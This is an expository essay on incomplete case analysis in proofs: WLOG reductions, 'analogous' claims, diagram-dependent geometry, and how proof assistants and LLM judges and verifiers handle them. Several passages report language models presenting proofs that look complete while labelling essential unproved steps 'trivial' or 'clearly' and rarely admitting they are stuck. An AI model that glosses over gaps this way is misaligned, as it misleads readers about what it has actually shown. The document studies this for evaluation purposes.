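On problems with a final answer, a model can skip a case and still answer correctly, as o3-mini-high did on the Putnam problem. Dekoninck and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell on such problems when they required a correct proof as well as a correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%. Skipped cases of this kind can account for at most these losses, which also include every other kind of faulty argument that reached the right answer.

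Expert judges also miss errors. About a tenth of the proofs in the corpus were each graded by two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p². Setting this equal to 0.904 gives p ≈ 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. The estimate assumes independence, but two judges who overlook the same missing case will agree that the proof is correct, so the judges' error rate on missing cases could be higher than 5%.

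### Newer models

Error breakdowns for models from late 2025 onwards are scarce. The 2026 version of Guo and colleagues' study adds overall results for Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale on the same 200 problems. Gemini 3 Pro proved 56.5% of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge and 63.5% with GPT-5 as judge, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale proved 66.5% and 76%, respectively. The breakdown by error type covers only the ten older models, so the share of the newer models' failures that involve missing cases is unknown.

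Claude Opus 4.6's 1,395 proofs of Euclid's propositions had 26 confirmed errors. Even if all 26 were missing cases, the rate would be below 2%. This rough ceiling covers only errors that someone noticed, and Euclid's propositions are much easier than olympiad problems.

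## When is "without loss of generality" justified?

Writers also leave cases out on purpose. In many proofs they treat only some of the cases "without loss of generality" (WLOG), claiming that the others follow from them. This WLOG reduction avoids repetition, and it is valid as long as the other cases do follow. Otherwise the proof is missing a case, and the phrase makes the gap harder to notice because it implies that the writer has already dealt with it.

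### The two conditions

Kammar and Pretnar (2026) use a small example in *Mathematical foundations for symmetric programming and reasoning*. If each of three objects is red or blue, at least two have the same colour. The proof assumes WLOG that the first object is red. If another object is also red, it matches the first, and otherwise the other two are both blue. If the first object is blue, exchanging the two colours everywhere makes it red, so the proof applies. Any two objects that match after the exchange also matched before it.

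In general, a WLOG reduction needs a transformation f that turns an arbitrary object x into an object f(x) in the restricted case, and f has to meet two conditions.

- **Preservation.** If x satisfies the hypotheses, so does f(x), and if the conclusion holds for f(x), it holds for x.
- **Coverage.** For every x that the hypotheses allow, some available transformation f puts f(x) in the restricted case.

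These conditions are enough to prove the theorem. Let x satisfy the hypotheses, and use coverage to find an f. Then f(x) satisfies the hypotheses and lies in the restricted case, so the written proof gives the conclusion for f(x). By preservation, the conclusion also holds for x.

The same transformation has to meet both conditions. Suppose someone claims that at least one of the three objects must be red, and "proves" it by assuming WLOG that the first one is. The claim is false, because all three could be blue. Exchanging the colours can always make the first object red, so coverage holds, but it turns "at least one is red" into "at least one is blue", so preservation fails. Reordering the objects preserves the claim, because it doesn't change how many are red, but it can't put a red object first when all three are blue, so coverage fails.

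Kammar and Pretnar observe that in a typical WLOG argument, the writer states and proves the restricted case but glosses over the transformation. The reader then has to work out which transformation the writer had in mind before checking anything.

### Full symmetry and cyclic symmetry

The most familiar WLOG step puts variables in order. Harrison (2009), in *Without Loss of Generality*, studied how to make such steps precise enough for a computer to check. One of his examples is Schur's inequality, which states that for nonnegative a, b, c and any integer k ≥ 0,

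aᵏ(a − b)(a − c) + bᵏ(b − a)(b − c) + cᵏ(c − a)(c − b) ≥ 0.

Swapping any two of the variables only rearranges the terms. Swaps can produce all six orderings of three numbers, so a proof may assume a ≤ b ≤ c. The left side equals

(c − b)(cᵏ(c − a) − bᵏ(b − a)) + aᵏ(c − a)(b − a),

and with the variables in this order, neither term is negative.

Many inequalities have a weaker, cyclic symmetry. They stay the same when a, b, c become b, c, a, but not when two variables change places. Consider the claim that for all positive a, b and c,

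a²b + b²c + c²a ≥ ab² + bc² + ca².

Replacing a, b, c by b, c, a leaves each side unchanged. A writer who notices this and assumes a ≥ b ≥ c can finish in one line, because the left side minus the right side is

(a − b)(b − c)(a − c),

and all three factors are then nonnegative. But the claim is false.

| (a, b, c) | a²b + b²c + c²a | ab² + bc² + ca² | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | 25 | 23 | yes |
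| (1, 2, 3) | 23 | 25 | no |

Rotating (1, 2, 3) gives (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) but never (3, 2, 1), so coverage fails. Swapping 1 and 3 would reach (3, 2, 1), but a swap exchanges the two sides of the inequality, so preservation fails.

Cyclic symmetry allows a proof to assume that a is the largest of the three numbers, because one of the rotations puts the largest number first. The proof must still cover both b ≥ c and c ≥ b. It is easy to miss the case c ≥ b by assuming that a is the largest and then adding that b ≥ c "by symmetry". This last step is unjustified because it requires swapping b and c, which cyclic symmetry alone does not allow.

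An invalid ordering can also produce a wrong answer. Suppose the task is to find the largest value of S = a²b + b²c + c²a for nonnegative a, b, c with a + b + c = 1. Let T = ab² + bc² + ca² be the sum with the opposite orientation. Schur's inequality with k = 1 states that a³ + b³ + c³ + 3abc ≥ S + T. Therefore

1 = (a + b + c)³ = a³ + b³ + c³ + 3(S + T) + 6abc ≥ 4(S + T),

and S + T is at most 1/4. If a solver assumes a ≤ b ≤ c, the factorisation above gives S ≤ T, so S ≤ 1/8. The values (0, 1/2, 1/2) reach 1/8, which makes it look like the answer.

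The correct answer is 4/27, about 0.148, which (2/3, 1/3, 0) reaches. To prove it, rotate the variables so that b is the middle one, which cyclic symmetry allows. Then c(b − a)(b − c) ≤ 0, and expanding gives b²c + c²a ≤ bc² + abc. So

S ≤ a²b + abc + bc² = b(a² + ac + c²) ≤ b(a + c)² = b(1 − b)² ≤ 4/27,

where the last step holds because b(1 − b)² is largest at b = 1/3. The proof never uses the order of a and c. In the false solution, every inequality is correct for the triples it considers, but those triples don't include the one with the largest value.

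### Rescaling

Another common reduction multiplies all the variables by the same number to give one quantity a convenient value. The bound just proved for a + b + c = 1 extends to all nonnegative a, b, c in the form

27(a²b + b²c + c²a) ≤ 4(a + b + c)³.

Dividing each variable by s = a + b + c makes the sum 1 and divides both sides by s³. This requires s ≠ 0, which excludes only the triple (0, 0, 0). Both sides are zero there, so one extra remark completes the proof.

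Scaling can change whether a² + b² ≥ a + b holds for positive a and b, because multiplying both variables by t multiplies the left side by t² but the right side only by t. A proof therefore can't assume a + b = 2 without loss of generality. Under that assumption, the inequality holds because a² + b² ≥ (a + b)²/2 = 2, but it fails for a = b = 1/2, where the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 1.

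Even when scaling preserves a claim, the claim can still fail at zero. Suppose a solver wants to show that if a, b and c are real numbers with b² ≥ 4ac, then ax² + bx + c = 0 has a real solution. Dividing the equation by a changes neither its solutions nor the truth of b² ≥ 4ac, so the solver assumes a = 1 and applies the quadratic formula. This covers every a ≠ 0. If a = 0 and b ≠ 0, the solution is −c/b. But if a = b = 0 and c = 1, the condition b² ≥ 4ac holds and the equation becomes 1 = 0, which has no solution. The statement is therefore false as written and needs the hypothesis that a and b are not both zero.

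Harrison includes the same restriction when he mentions scaling as a possible extension of his methods. Scaling can turn a point (0, a) into (0, 1) only if a is nonzero.

### Reductions that are not symmetries

Some valid WLOG steps replace an object with a simpler one that can't be turned back into the original. One example comes from the second problem of the USAMO 2025, on which Claude 3.7 missed a case. The original problem gives integers n > k ≥ 1 and a real polynomial P of degree n with distinct, nonzero roots. It assumes that whenever a real polynomial aₖxᵏ + … + a₁x + a₀ divides P, at least one of the coefficients a₀, …, aₖ is zero. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

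The reference solution printed by Ma and colleagues starts by considering any k + 1 roots of P and assuming WLOG that n = k + 1. Relabelling or scaling cannot change the degree of a polynomial, so the step needs a different justification. Suppose, for a contradiction, that all the roots of P are real. Pick any k + 1 of them and let Q be the product of the factors x − r for those roots. Then Q is a real polynomial of degree k + 1 with distinct nonzero roots. Any divisor of Q also divides P, so Q also satisfies the hypothesis about zero coefficients. If the theorem holds for n = k + 1, then Q has a nonreal root, which is a contradiction because all the roots of Q are real.

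The reduction meets both conditions from the start of this section. The hypotheses pass from P to Q, the conclusion passes back because every root of Q is a root of P, and n > k guarantees k + 1 roots to pick. Many different polynomials P can lead to the same Q, which is fine because the argument never has to recover P. The assumption of real roots must come before the reduction, because a selection that included a nonreal root but not its complex conjugate would give a Q with nonreal coefficients, to which the theorem doesn't apply. The printed solution leaves this order implicit.

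The reduction is useful because when n = k + 1, removing any one root leaves a divisor of degree k. This gives n divisors, each with a zero coefficient. The first and last coefficients can't be zero, so only n − 2 positions remain, and two divisors must have a zero in the same position. Comparing them shows that the product of their common factors has two consecutive zero coefficients, which is impossible for a polynomial with distinct real roots.

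A different reduction, "WLOG k = 1", is invalid, though it might look just as natural. The case k = 1 is easy: P has no real roots, because a real root r would give the divisor x − r, which has no zero coefficient and so violates the hypothesis. This doesn't settle larger k, because some polynomials satisfy the hypothesis for k = 2 but not for k = 1. For example, the only real quadratic divisors of (x − 1)(x² + 1) are constant multiples of x² + 1, which have a zero coefficient, but its linear divisor x − 1 has none.

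In the marking scheme that Ma and colleagues print for this problem, reducing to n = k + 1 and setting up the argument earns 1 of the 7 points. A proof that doesn't justify the reduction can score at most 6. The scheme also lists "Unjustified WLOG" among the things that earn no credit.

Both rules apply to a bare "WLOG n = k + 1", since it is a reduction without justification and also an unjustified WLOG. They agree if "no credit" applies only to that step, because an otherwise complete proof then loses the 1 point for the reduction and scores 6, the same as the cap. But the scheme's wording also allows a grader to apply "no credit" to the whole proof and give 0.

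The wording also doesn't distinguish a valid reduction that lacks an explanation from an invalid one. The missing explanation for n = k + 1 takes a few lines, but no explanation could justify "WLOG k = 1". Under this scheme, a complete proof for k = 1 earns 1 point as an alternative to the reduction, which seems about right for how much it contributes to the full problem.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated checker in which one component looks for possible errors in a solution and another labels each reported error as not real, minor, or substantial enough to invalidate the solution. These labels could distinguish a missing explanation for n = k + 1, which would be a real but minor error, from "WLOG k = 1", which would be a substantial one. To choose between those labels, the checker would have to test whether the reduction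 is valid.

### How proof assistants check the reduction

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so writing "WLOG" in one is not enough. Harrison considers two meanings of the phrase. It may be shorthand for several nearly identical proofs, of which the writer gives one and leaves the rest to the reader, as in an analogy claim. Or it may appeal to a general logical principle by which the special case implies the general one. He prefers the second. Repeating the proof of Schur's inequality for all six orderings would be clumsy and slow, and he argues that it would not be faithful to the informal proof.

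Harrison therefore proved a theorem about WLOG itself in a proof assistant called HOL Light. For any property of three real numbers, the theorem requires the user to show two things:

- if the property holds for x, y, z, it also holds for y, x, z and for x, z, y;
- the property holds whenever x ≤ y ≤ z.

The property then holds for all x, y and z. Two swaps are enough because repeating them produces every ordering. For Schur's inequality, HOL Light proved the symmetry automatically from the basic rules of addition and multiplication. The false cyclic inequality would fail the symmetry check because it holds for (3, 2, 1) but not for (2, 3, 1), where the two sides are 23 and 25.

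WLOG takes more work to justify in geometry. To put a triangle's corner at the origin, a proof must show that moving the whole figure preserves everything the theorem mentions, such as angles, distances and midpoints. Harrison quotes the mathematician Thomas Hales, who needed nearly a hundred lemmas for a symmetry argument in a formal proof. Harrison stored one theorem for each geometric concept, stating how that concept behaves when the figure moves, and had the program combine them. If the stored theorems are not enough, the program returns the unproved part to the user.

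The stored theorems also record which transformations are safe. Rotations and reflections both preserve angles, but a reflection can change the sign of the cross product, a way of multiplying two vectors in three-dimensional space. A WLOG step in a proof about cross products may therefore rotate the figure but not reflect it. Whether the transformations cover every case can also depend on the dimension. In two or more dimensions, a rotation can carry any vector to any other of the same length, but on a line no rotation carries 1 to −1.

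The proof assistant Lean has a command called `wlog`. According to the documentation of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, `wlog h : P` splits a proof into two goals. In the main goal, the user proves the theorem with P as an extra assumption. In the other, the user proves the theorem when P is false, but may assume that the theorem holds whenever P does.

For example, suppose we prove the identity max(x, y) + min(x, y) = x + y by assuming WLOG that x ≤ y. In the main goal, the maximum is y and the minimum is x, so the identity holds. In the other goal, y < x, and the user applies the main result with x and y exchanged to get max(y, x) + min(y, x) = y + x, which is the same identity. For the false cyclic inequality with the assumption a ≥ b ≥ c, the main goal is provable but the other goal is not, because it includes the counterexample (1, 2, 3).

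An older version of the `wlog` tactic, documented in mathlib's *tactic.wlog*, required the user to prove three things separately: that the permitted reorderings cover all cases, that the theorem holds for one ordering, and that the result carries over to the others. The current version combines the first and third into a single goal, which the user can prove by any valid method. Kammar and Pretnar point out that some commands of this kind involve no symmetry.

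A command for Isabelle, another proof assistant, handles a reduction of this sort. *Wlog* (Unruh, 2024) gives the example of a theorem that, for a nonzero complex number c, exactly n complex numbers z satisfy zⁿ = c. The proof assumes WLOG that n > 0, and Isabelle requires a proof for n = 0. In ordinary mathematics, the theorem is false for n = 0 and c = 1, because z⁰ = 1 for every z and there are infinitely many solutions. In Isabelle it is true, because Isabelle's counting function gives infinite sets the size 0. A reader who wants the ordinary theorem therefore still has to notice this convention, even though the command makes the user prove the n = 0 case.

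### Invalid WLOG steps in model proofs

Researchers have published few examples of invalid WLOG steps written by language models. A clear one comes from Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. They built IneqMath, a collection of olympiad-level inequality problems, and used model judges to check the steps of solutions as well as the final answers. One problem asks for the smallest constant C such that

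x(x − y)(z − x) ≤ C

for all x, y and z between 0 and 1. The printed solution, by an unnamed model, assumes WLOG that y = z = 1. The expression becomes −x(1 − x)², which has a maximum of 0 and a minimum of −4/27. The solution states both values correctly and then answers C = 4/27, although its own calculation would give C = 0.

The correct answer happens to be 4/27. At (2/3, 0, 1) the expression equals 4/27, but replacing y with 1 changes it to −2/27. So an upper bound for the restricted case does not give an upper bound for the original problem.

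Two valid reductions solve the problem. First, exchanging y and z leaves the expression unchanged, so we can assume y ≤ z. The expression can then be positive only if y < x < z. Second, when y < x < z, lowering y to 0 and raising z to 1 cannot make the expression smaller, so it is at most x²(1 − x), which has a maximum of 4/27 at x = 2/3. This second reduction is not a symmetry, since it may change the expression's value, but it is valid because any upper bound for the new value also holds for the old one.

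The logical-gap judge, o4-mini, accepted the solution because it showed the derivative and checked all the critical points. According to the accompanying expert comment, the judge checked the deductions inside the chosen case but not whether the choice was valid. The same judge had agreed with human labels 96% of the time on the development set.

Sheng and colleagues also print a solution with a similar mistake that doesn't use the phrase "WLOG". It sets three variables equal to one another in a symmetric inequality, finds the best constant for that case and presents it as the answer for all nonnegative values. Full symmetry lets a solver order the variables but not set them equal. For example, ab(a + b) + bc(b + c) + ca(c + a) is fully symmetric. If a + b + c = 1, it equals 2/9 when the variables are equal but reaches 1/4 at (1/2, 1/2, 0). Another model judge, meant to catch generalisations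 from special cases, accepted this solution too.

Mistakes of this kind may be more common than the published examples suggest. Across the models that Sheng and colleagues tested, the judges found logical gaps in 85.0% of solutions on average and improper generalisation from special cases in 59.7%. Neither figure counts WLOG steps separately, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The judging form used by Guo and colleagues has no label for an invalid WLOG reduction, so a judge could record one as "Hidden Assumption", "Over Generalization" or "Wrong Division".

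## Does "the remaining cases are analogous" count as a proof?

An analogy claim is a sentence such as "the remaining cases are analogous" that replaces a written proof of those cases. In a WLOG reduction, a transformation turns the omitted case into the written one. An analogy claim often has no such transformation, so the reader has to recheck each line of the written argument with one thing changed. The claim is a fair abbreviation of a proof if the reader can tell what to change and the changed argument works; otherwise it is only a claim that a proof exists.

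### A test for analogy claims

The test has three steps.

1. Name the substitution that turns the written case into the omitted one, such as changing a sign, swapping two points or replacing one prime with another.
2. List the facts that the written case uses. Some of them may be unstated, such as a number being odd or a quantity being positive.
3. Check that each fact, and the conclusion, is still true after the substitution.

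Take the claim that if n is not a multiple of 3, then n² leaves remainder 1 on division by 3. Every such n has the form 3q + 1 or 3q − 1. In the first case,

(3q + 1)² = 9q² + 6q + 1,

and the first two terms are multiples of 3. Suppose the proof then ends with "the case 3q − 1 is analogous". The substitution replaces +1 with −1. The written case uses two facts, that the terms containing q are multiples of 3 and that the last term is 1. Both survive, because the middle term only changes sign and (−1)² = 1. The analogy claim is legitimate.

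If we replace squares with cubes, the first case still works, since (3q + 1)³ = 27q³ + 27q² + 9q + 1. But in the second case the last term becomes (−1)³ = −1, so cubes of numbers of the form 3q − 1 leave remainder 2, as 2³ = 8 does. The sentence "the case 3q − 1 is analogous" would look equally natural in both proofs.

If the substitution is a symmetry of the whole problem, the third step is quick, because a symmetry preserves all the hypotheses. Replacing one prime with another is not a symmetry, so the reader has to check the argument line by line. If a fact fails in the third step, the written argument doesn't carry over. The theorem may still be true in the omitted case, as it is for odd n in the claim that n⁴ + 4ⁿ is composite, but that case then needs a different proof.

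### A claim that fails at 8

The units modulo m are the remainders that have no common factor with m. They form a group under multiplication, and the group is cyclic if the powers of one unit include all the others. Modulo 9, for example, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 8, 7, 5 and 1, which are all six units. Here is a claim and its proof.

Claim: for every prime p and every k ≥ 1, the units modulo pᵏ form a cyclic group.

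The proof treats odd p and ends with "p = 2 is analogous". There are pᵏ⁻¹(p − 1) units modulo pᵏ, and the proof needs a unit whose order, the smallest positive power that makes it 1, equals this number. It is enough to find one unit of order p − 1 and another of order pᵏ⁻¹, because these orders have no common factor and the product of the two units therefore has order pᵏ⁻¹(p − 1). The case k = 1 is a standard theorem, which also supplies a unit of order p − 1 for larger k.

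For k ≥ 2, the unit of order pᵏ⁻¹ is 1 + p. To see why, take any number x = 1 + upᵐ with m ≥ 1 and expand its p-th power:

xᵖ = 1 + upᵐ⁺¹ + (p(p − 1)/2)·u²p²ᵐ + … + uᵖpᵖᵐ.

If p is odd, every term after the first two is a multiple of pᵐ⁺². In the third term, (p − 1)/2 is a whole number, so the term is a multiple of p²ᵐ⁺¹, and 2m + 1 ≥ m + 2. The later terms are multiples of p³ᵐ, and 3m ≥ m + 2. So taking a p-th power raises the exponent m by one and changes u only by a multiple of p. Starting from 1 + p and doing this k − 2 times gives

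(1 + p)^(p^(k−2)) ≡ 1 + pᵏ⁻¹ (mod pᵏ).

This is not 1, but its p-th power is 1, so 1 + p has order pᵏ⁻¹. For p = 3 and k = 3, the formula gives 4³ ≡ 1 + 9 = 10 modulo 27, which is correct because 4³ = 64 = 2 · 27 + 10.

The substitution in "p = 2 is analogous" replaces p with 2. Most of the facts survive.

| Fact used for odd p | For p = 2 |
|---|---|
| There are pᵏ⁻¹(p − 1) units | True: there are 2ᵏ⁻¹ |
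| Some unit has order p − 1 | True: 1 has order 1 |
| (p − 1)/2 is a whole number | False: it is 1/2 |

The third fact controls the expansion. When p = 2 and x = 3, the expansion is 3² = 1 + 4 + 4, and the last 4 is not a multiple of 8. The formula gives 3² a remainder of 5 modulo 8, but the actual remainder is 1. So 3 has order 2, but the proof requires a unit of order 4.

This shows only that 3 was a bad choice. Testing the claim itself requires checking the other units modulo 8, which are 1, 5 and 7. Their squares are 1, 25 and 49, which all leave remainder 1 when divided by 8. No unit has order 4, so the group is not cyclic. The claim also fails for every higher power of 2, because a unit whose powers gave all the units modulo 2ᵏ would also give all the units modulo 8.

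The claim is true modulo 2 and modulo 4, so checking the two smallest powers of 2 would not reveal the error. For p = 2, the third term of the expansion is u²2²ᵐ, which is a multiple of 2ᵐ⁺² when m ≥ 2. The calculation therefore works if it starts from 5 = 1 + 2² instead of 3. But it then proves a different theorem from the one claimed, namely that 5 has order 2ᵏ⁻² for k ≥ 3, so its powers make up exactly half of the units.

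### "Trivial" and "clearly" in model proofs

Claude 3.7's attempt at Problem 2 of the USAMO 2025 contains a failed analogy claim as well as a missing case. The product of the factors x − r over the k − 1 fixed roots has coefficients T₀ = 1, T₁, T₂ and so on, from the highest power down and ignoring signs. Adding one more root r changes Tⱼ to Tⱼ + rTⱼ₋₁. If the new coefficient is zero for two different values of r, subtracting one equation from the other gives Tⱼ₋₁ = 0. In the excerpt that Petrov and colleagues print, Claude then writes "Continuing this logic" and concludes that every coefficient is zero, which contradicts T₀ = 1.

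The substitution here replaces j with j − 1. The argument for j used the fact that two values of r both make the coefficient at position j zero, and nothing establishes this for position j − 1. A product with nonreal roots shows that the logic doesn't continue:

(x³ − 1)(x − r) = x⁴ − rx³ − x + r.

The x² coefficient is zero for every r, so the subtraction correctly gives T₁ = 0. Continuing would give T₀ = 0, which is false. All the roots are real in Claude's setting, so the rule against two consecutive zero coefficients would give the contradiction the proof needs, but the printed argument doesn't use that rule. Even with it, the proof would still miss the case where the candidates fail at different coefficients.

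Petrov and colleagues report a broader habit in o3-mini, which frequently called essential steps "trivial" even though the prompt had told every model to include all the steps and warned that skipping important ones would lower the grade. The paper doesn't count these steps or sort them by whether o3-mini could have proved them. The model averaged only 0.9 points out of 42, but according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, models like o3-mini seemed to have much of the raw material for these problems, so it may have been able to prove some of the steps it called trivial.

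More recent systems do something similar on harder problems. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses separate model calls to plan, write and check proofs of open research problems. While developing it, the team experimented with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The models often identified what needed proof but wrote "clearly" or "it is straightforward to verify" at the hard step, while reproving well-known lemmas and justifying routine steps at length. A long, detailed proof can therefore look complete even when its hardest step is unproved.

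To counter this, QED requires the prover to tag every nontrivial original step and to spell out every bound and case inside the tag. The verifier looks for vague words inside the tags, hard steps left untagged, and routine steps tagged as hard. The tags are useful because they make the prover identify the hard steps, so a reader knows where to look. Banning "clearly" would achieve little by itself, since a prover can delete the word and leave the gap.

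An and colleagues removed the tagging requirement for two probability problems that QED had solved, both of which ask for matching lower and upper bounds. Without the tags, the prover worked out the easier lower bound but only sketched the harder upper bound. They also gave each problem to GPT-5.5 Pro five times, each time in a single query, and all ten attempts omitted essential steps. This evidence is thin because it covers only two problems, chosen because QED had succeeded on them. An and colleagues present it as a diagnosis, not as an estimate of how often the fault occurs.

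Dekoninck and colleagues told judges for the Open Proof Corpus to mark a proof as incorrect if it called a step trivial and the reason was not immediately obvious. Readers may give a human expert the benefit of the doubt in such cases, but the judges were to assume that the model did not know how to derive the step. In the prompt, Dekoninck and colleagues asked the models for a proof and "not a proof outline", warned them that judges would treat an unexplained step as one the model could not explain, and invited them to admit uncertainty.

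The corpus gives a good reason for the rule. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 contained a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of these. If a model rarely reports that it is stuck, its confidence in a step is weak evidence that it has a proof.

The rule allows brevity. A proof that calls squares of numbers of the form 3q − 1 "analogous" to the written case would pass, because the reason is obvious. "Odd n is similar" in the proof about n⁴ + 4ⁿ would fail, and so would "p = 2 is analogous". The rule can also fail a proof whose missing step the model could have written, as o3-mini-high could for n = 2 in the Putnam problem. Failing such a proof is reasonable if the aim is to judge the text, but it would be misleading as a measure of what the model can do.

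Dekoninck and colleagues also had o4-mini prepare a list of possible issues for the human judges. They told it to highlight any step that a proof called trivial or obvious, even if it agreed, and to leave the decision to the judge. But the list could contain at most four issues, so it might omit a minor claim that cases are analogous if the proof was badly flawed.

### Critical errors and justification gaps

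An automated checker has to decide what to do when it finds an analogy claim. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025), a language model writes a solution, a verifier lists its faults, and the first model revises the solution, over many rounds. The same underlying model serves as both solver and verifier. The verifier sorts each fault into one of two classes.

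- A critical error breaks the logical chain, either through a fallacy or through a false statement. The verifier stops checking the steps that depend on it but still checks independent parts. The prompt's own example is a proof by cases, where an error in one case does not excuse the verifier from reading the others.
- A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be right but whose argument is incomplete or "hand-wavy". The verifier explains the gap, assumes for the sake of argument that the conclusion is true, and checks everything that follows.

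Even when the verifier makes the assumption in the second class, it must report the gap, and under the prompt a solution is correct only if every step is rigorously justified. Huang and Yang divide gaps into major and minor. They reject a solution if critical errors or major gaps persist through the revisions, but note that a minor gap can sometimes be considered a concise argument.

The prompt has no separate rule for an omitted case, so the classification depends on whether the conclusion holds in that case. "Odd n is similar", in the proof about n⁴ + 4ⁿ, is a major justification gap because the conclusion is true but the proof contains no argument for it. "p = 2 is analogous" is a critical error because the conclusion is false at 8. The two sentences look alike, so the verifier has to work through the omitted case to classify them correctly. But its instructions are to act as a verifier,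 not a solver, and not to fill any gaps, so it may well call both of them justification gaps.

Whether a verifier calls the analogy claim a gap or a critical error affects the rest of the check. Suppose the proof next says that x² ≡ 1 (mod pᵏ) has at most two solutions because the units modulo pᵏ form a cyclic group. A verifier that has assumed the claim about cyclic groups will accept this step, even though there are four solutions modulo 8. A verifier that had called the claim a critical error would have skipped this step but still checked the argument for odd p, which is correct. The label also affects the revision. A writer told of a gap will try to prove the case p = 2, whereas one told of an error knows that the statement has to change.

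The verifier must quote the phrase where each fault occurs. This is easy when the proof says the remaining cases are analogous, but harder when it never mentions the missing case.

Huang and Yang say that their verifier seldom misses critical errors, and they accept a solution only if it passes five checks. However, they don't report any measurements of the verifier's accuracy. If it had an independent 50% chance of missing a fault on each check, it would miss the fault all five times in about 3% of cases. But repeating the check won't help if the verifier always accepts "p = 2 is analogous" as a concise argument.

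Their instructions to the model that writes the solution include a more honest option. If the model can't finish, it should present what it can prove, and the instructions list a full proof of one or more cases as an example of a worthwhile partial result. A model that can prove the theorem only for odd p can state that restriction, which makes its solution a correct proof of a smaller theorem.

### When leaving cases out is reasonable

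Mathematicians often write "similarly" and "by the same argument", and a rule that rejected every such phrase would reject much of the published literature. Official contest solutions are also short, and Dekoninck and colleagues warned o4-mini that the reference solutions it received were often "overly succinct". According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, when a contestant leaves out part of a proof, the people who settle the marks need a standard answer to how big the gap is. Huang and Yang acknowledge that their verifier sometimes reports gaps that mathematicians would not consider gaps.

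Writing out every case also has drawbacks. It can hide the one case that needs a new idea among several that don't, and each additional case is another place to make a mistake. A reader who has just checked two nearly identical paragraphs may skim the third and miss that it differs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's solution to the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which Huang and Yang print, shows how much repetition an analogy claim can save. In the problem, a line is sunny if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. Part of the solution proves that three lines, exactly two of them sunny, cannot cover the six points (a, b) with a and b positive integers and a + b ≤ 4.

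Suppose the non-sunny line passes through three of the points. Then it is x = 1, y = 1 or x + y = 4. If it is x = 1, the points (2, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 1) remain, and one of the two sunny lines has to pass through two of them. But the lines through pairs of these points are x = 2, y = 1 and x + y = 4, none of which is sunny. Gemini then writes out the same argument for y = 1 and for x + y = 4.

An analogy claim would be legitimate here. Exchanging a and b turns the line x = 1 into y = 1, and replacing (a, b) with (5 − a − b, b) turns it into x + y = 4. The argument uses only the six points, which lines pass through which points, and which lines are sunny. Both substitutions permute the six points and send lines to lines. They also permute the three forbidden directions, so sunny lines stay sunny. The same substitutions carry x = 2 to y = 2 and to x + y = 3, the three lines that Gemini considers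 next. A sentence naming the two substitutions could replace the repeated arguments in both places, and a reader could check it by applying them to the six points.

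## Why can a geometry proof hold for one diagram and fail for another?

A geometry proof can leave out cases without using a phrase such as "similarly" or "without loss of generality". The writer relies on something that is true in a diagram, real or imagined. The diagram shows one arrangement of the points, but the theorem usually covers many.

Some facts that enter a proof this way concern position, such as the order of points on a line, whether a point is inside or outside an angle, or whether two angles add up to a third or differ by it. A proof that needs such a fact holds only for diagrams where the fact is true. Other facts rule out a degenerate configuration. "The intersection of the two lines" exists only if the lines aren't parallel, and "the second point where the line meets the circle" is a new point only if the line isn't tangent to the circle.

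A positional fact usually fails for a whole range of diagrams, whereas a degenerate configuration is a rare exception that disappears if one point moves slightly. Such a configuration often marks the boundary between two positions, since a point moving from inside an angle to outside it must cross one of the sides. Likewise, in o4-mini's proof about isosceles trapezoids, the foot of a perpendicular must coincide with a corner before moving past it.

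### A proof of the inscribed angle theorem

Guo and colleagues include another proof by o4-mini whose validity depends on the diagram. A circle has centre O and a chord AB that does not pass through O, and C is a point on the circle on the same side of AB as O. The task is to prove that ∠ACB is half of ∠AOB. The proof has three steps.

1. Since OA = OC, triangle OAC has equal base angles, x. Likewise, triangle OBC has equal base angles, y.
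2. The angle at C is the sum of two of them, so ∠ACB = x + y.
3. The angles AOC = 180° − 2x, COB = 180° − 2y and AOB fill the full turn around O, so they sum to 360° and ∠AOB = 2(x + y).

If A, B and C are now at 0°, 80° and 100° on the circle, then ∠AOC is 100°, so x = 40°, and ∠COB is 20°, so y = 80°. Step 2 gives ∠ACB = 120°. But O lies outside the angle ACB, so the true angle is the difference, 80° − 40° = 40°.

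Step 3 is also wrong, because 100° + 20° + 80° is 200°, not 360°. The step gives ∠AOB = 240°, but the angle is 80°. The proof still ends with the correct equation because 120° is half of 240°, even though both values it implies are wrong. The judge's printed comment marks only step 2.

With A and B fixed, C can be anywhere between 80° and 360°. The centre lies inside ∠ACB only when C is between 180° and 260°, so the proof doesn't cover more than two thirds of the allowed positions. In a typical textbook diagram, C is roughly opposite the chord, near 220°, where every step is correct.

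A complete proof draws the diameter CD and treats three cases.

- If O lies on a side of the angle, say CA, then D is A. The exterior angle of triangle OBC at O is ∠AOB, so ∠AOB = 2y, and ∠ACB = y.
- If O lies inside the angle, the first case gives ∠ACD = ½∠AOD and ∠DCB = ½∠DOB. Adding these equations proves the theorem.
- If O lies outside the angle, the same two equations hold, but one has to subtract them. In the example, D is at 280°. The angles at C are 40° and 80°, those at O are 80° and 160°, and the differences are 40° and 80°.

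The hypothesis that C and O are on the same side of AB matters only in the second case. If C were at 40°, on the short arc, the two angles at O would add up to 280° instead of 80°, and ∠ACB would be 140°.

### Directed angles

A different definition of angle can replace the three cases with one calculation. The directed angle ∡(ℓ, m) is the angle through which the line ℓ must turn anticlockwise to become parallel to the line m. It counts only modulo 180°, because half a turn brings a line back to itself. For any three lines,

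∡(ℓ, m) + ∡(m, n) = ∡(ℓ, n),

whatever order they come in, so the writer never has to decide whether to add or subtract.

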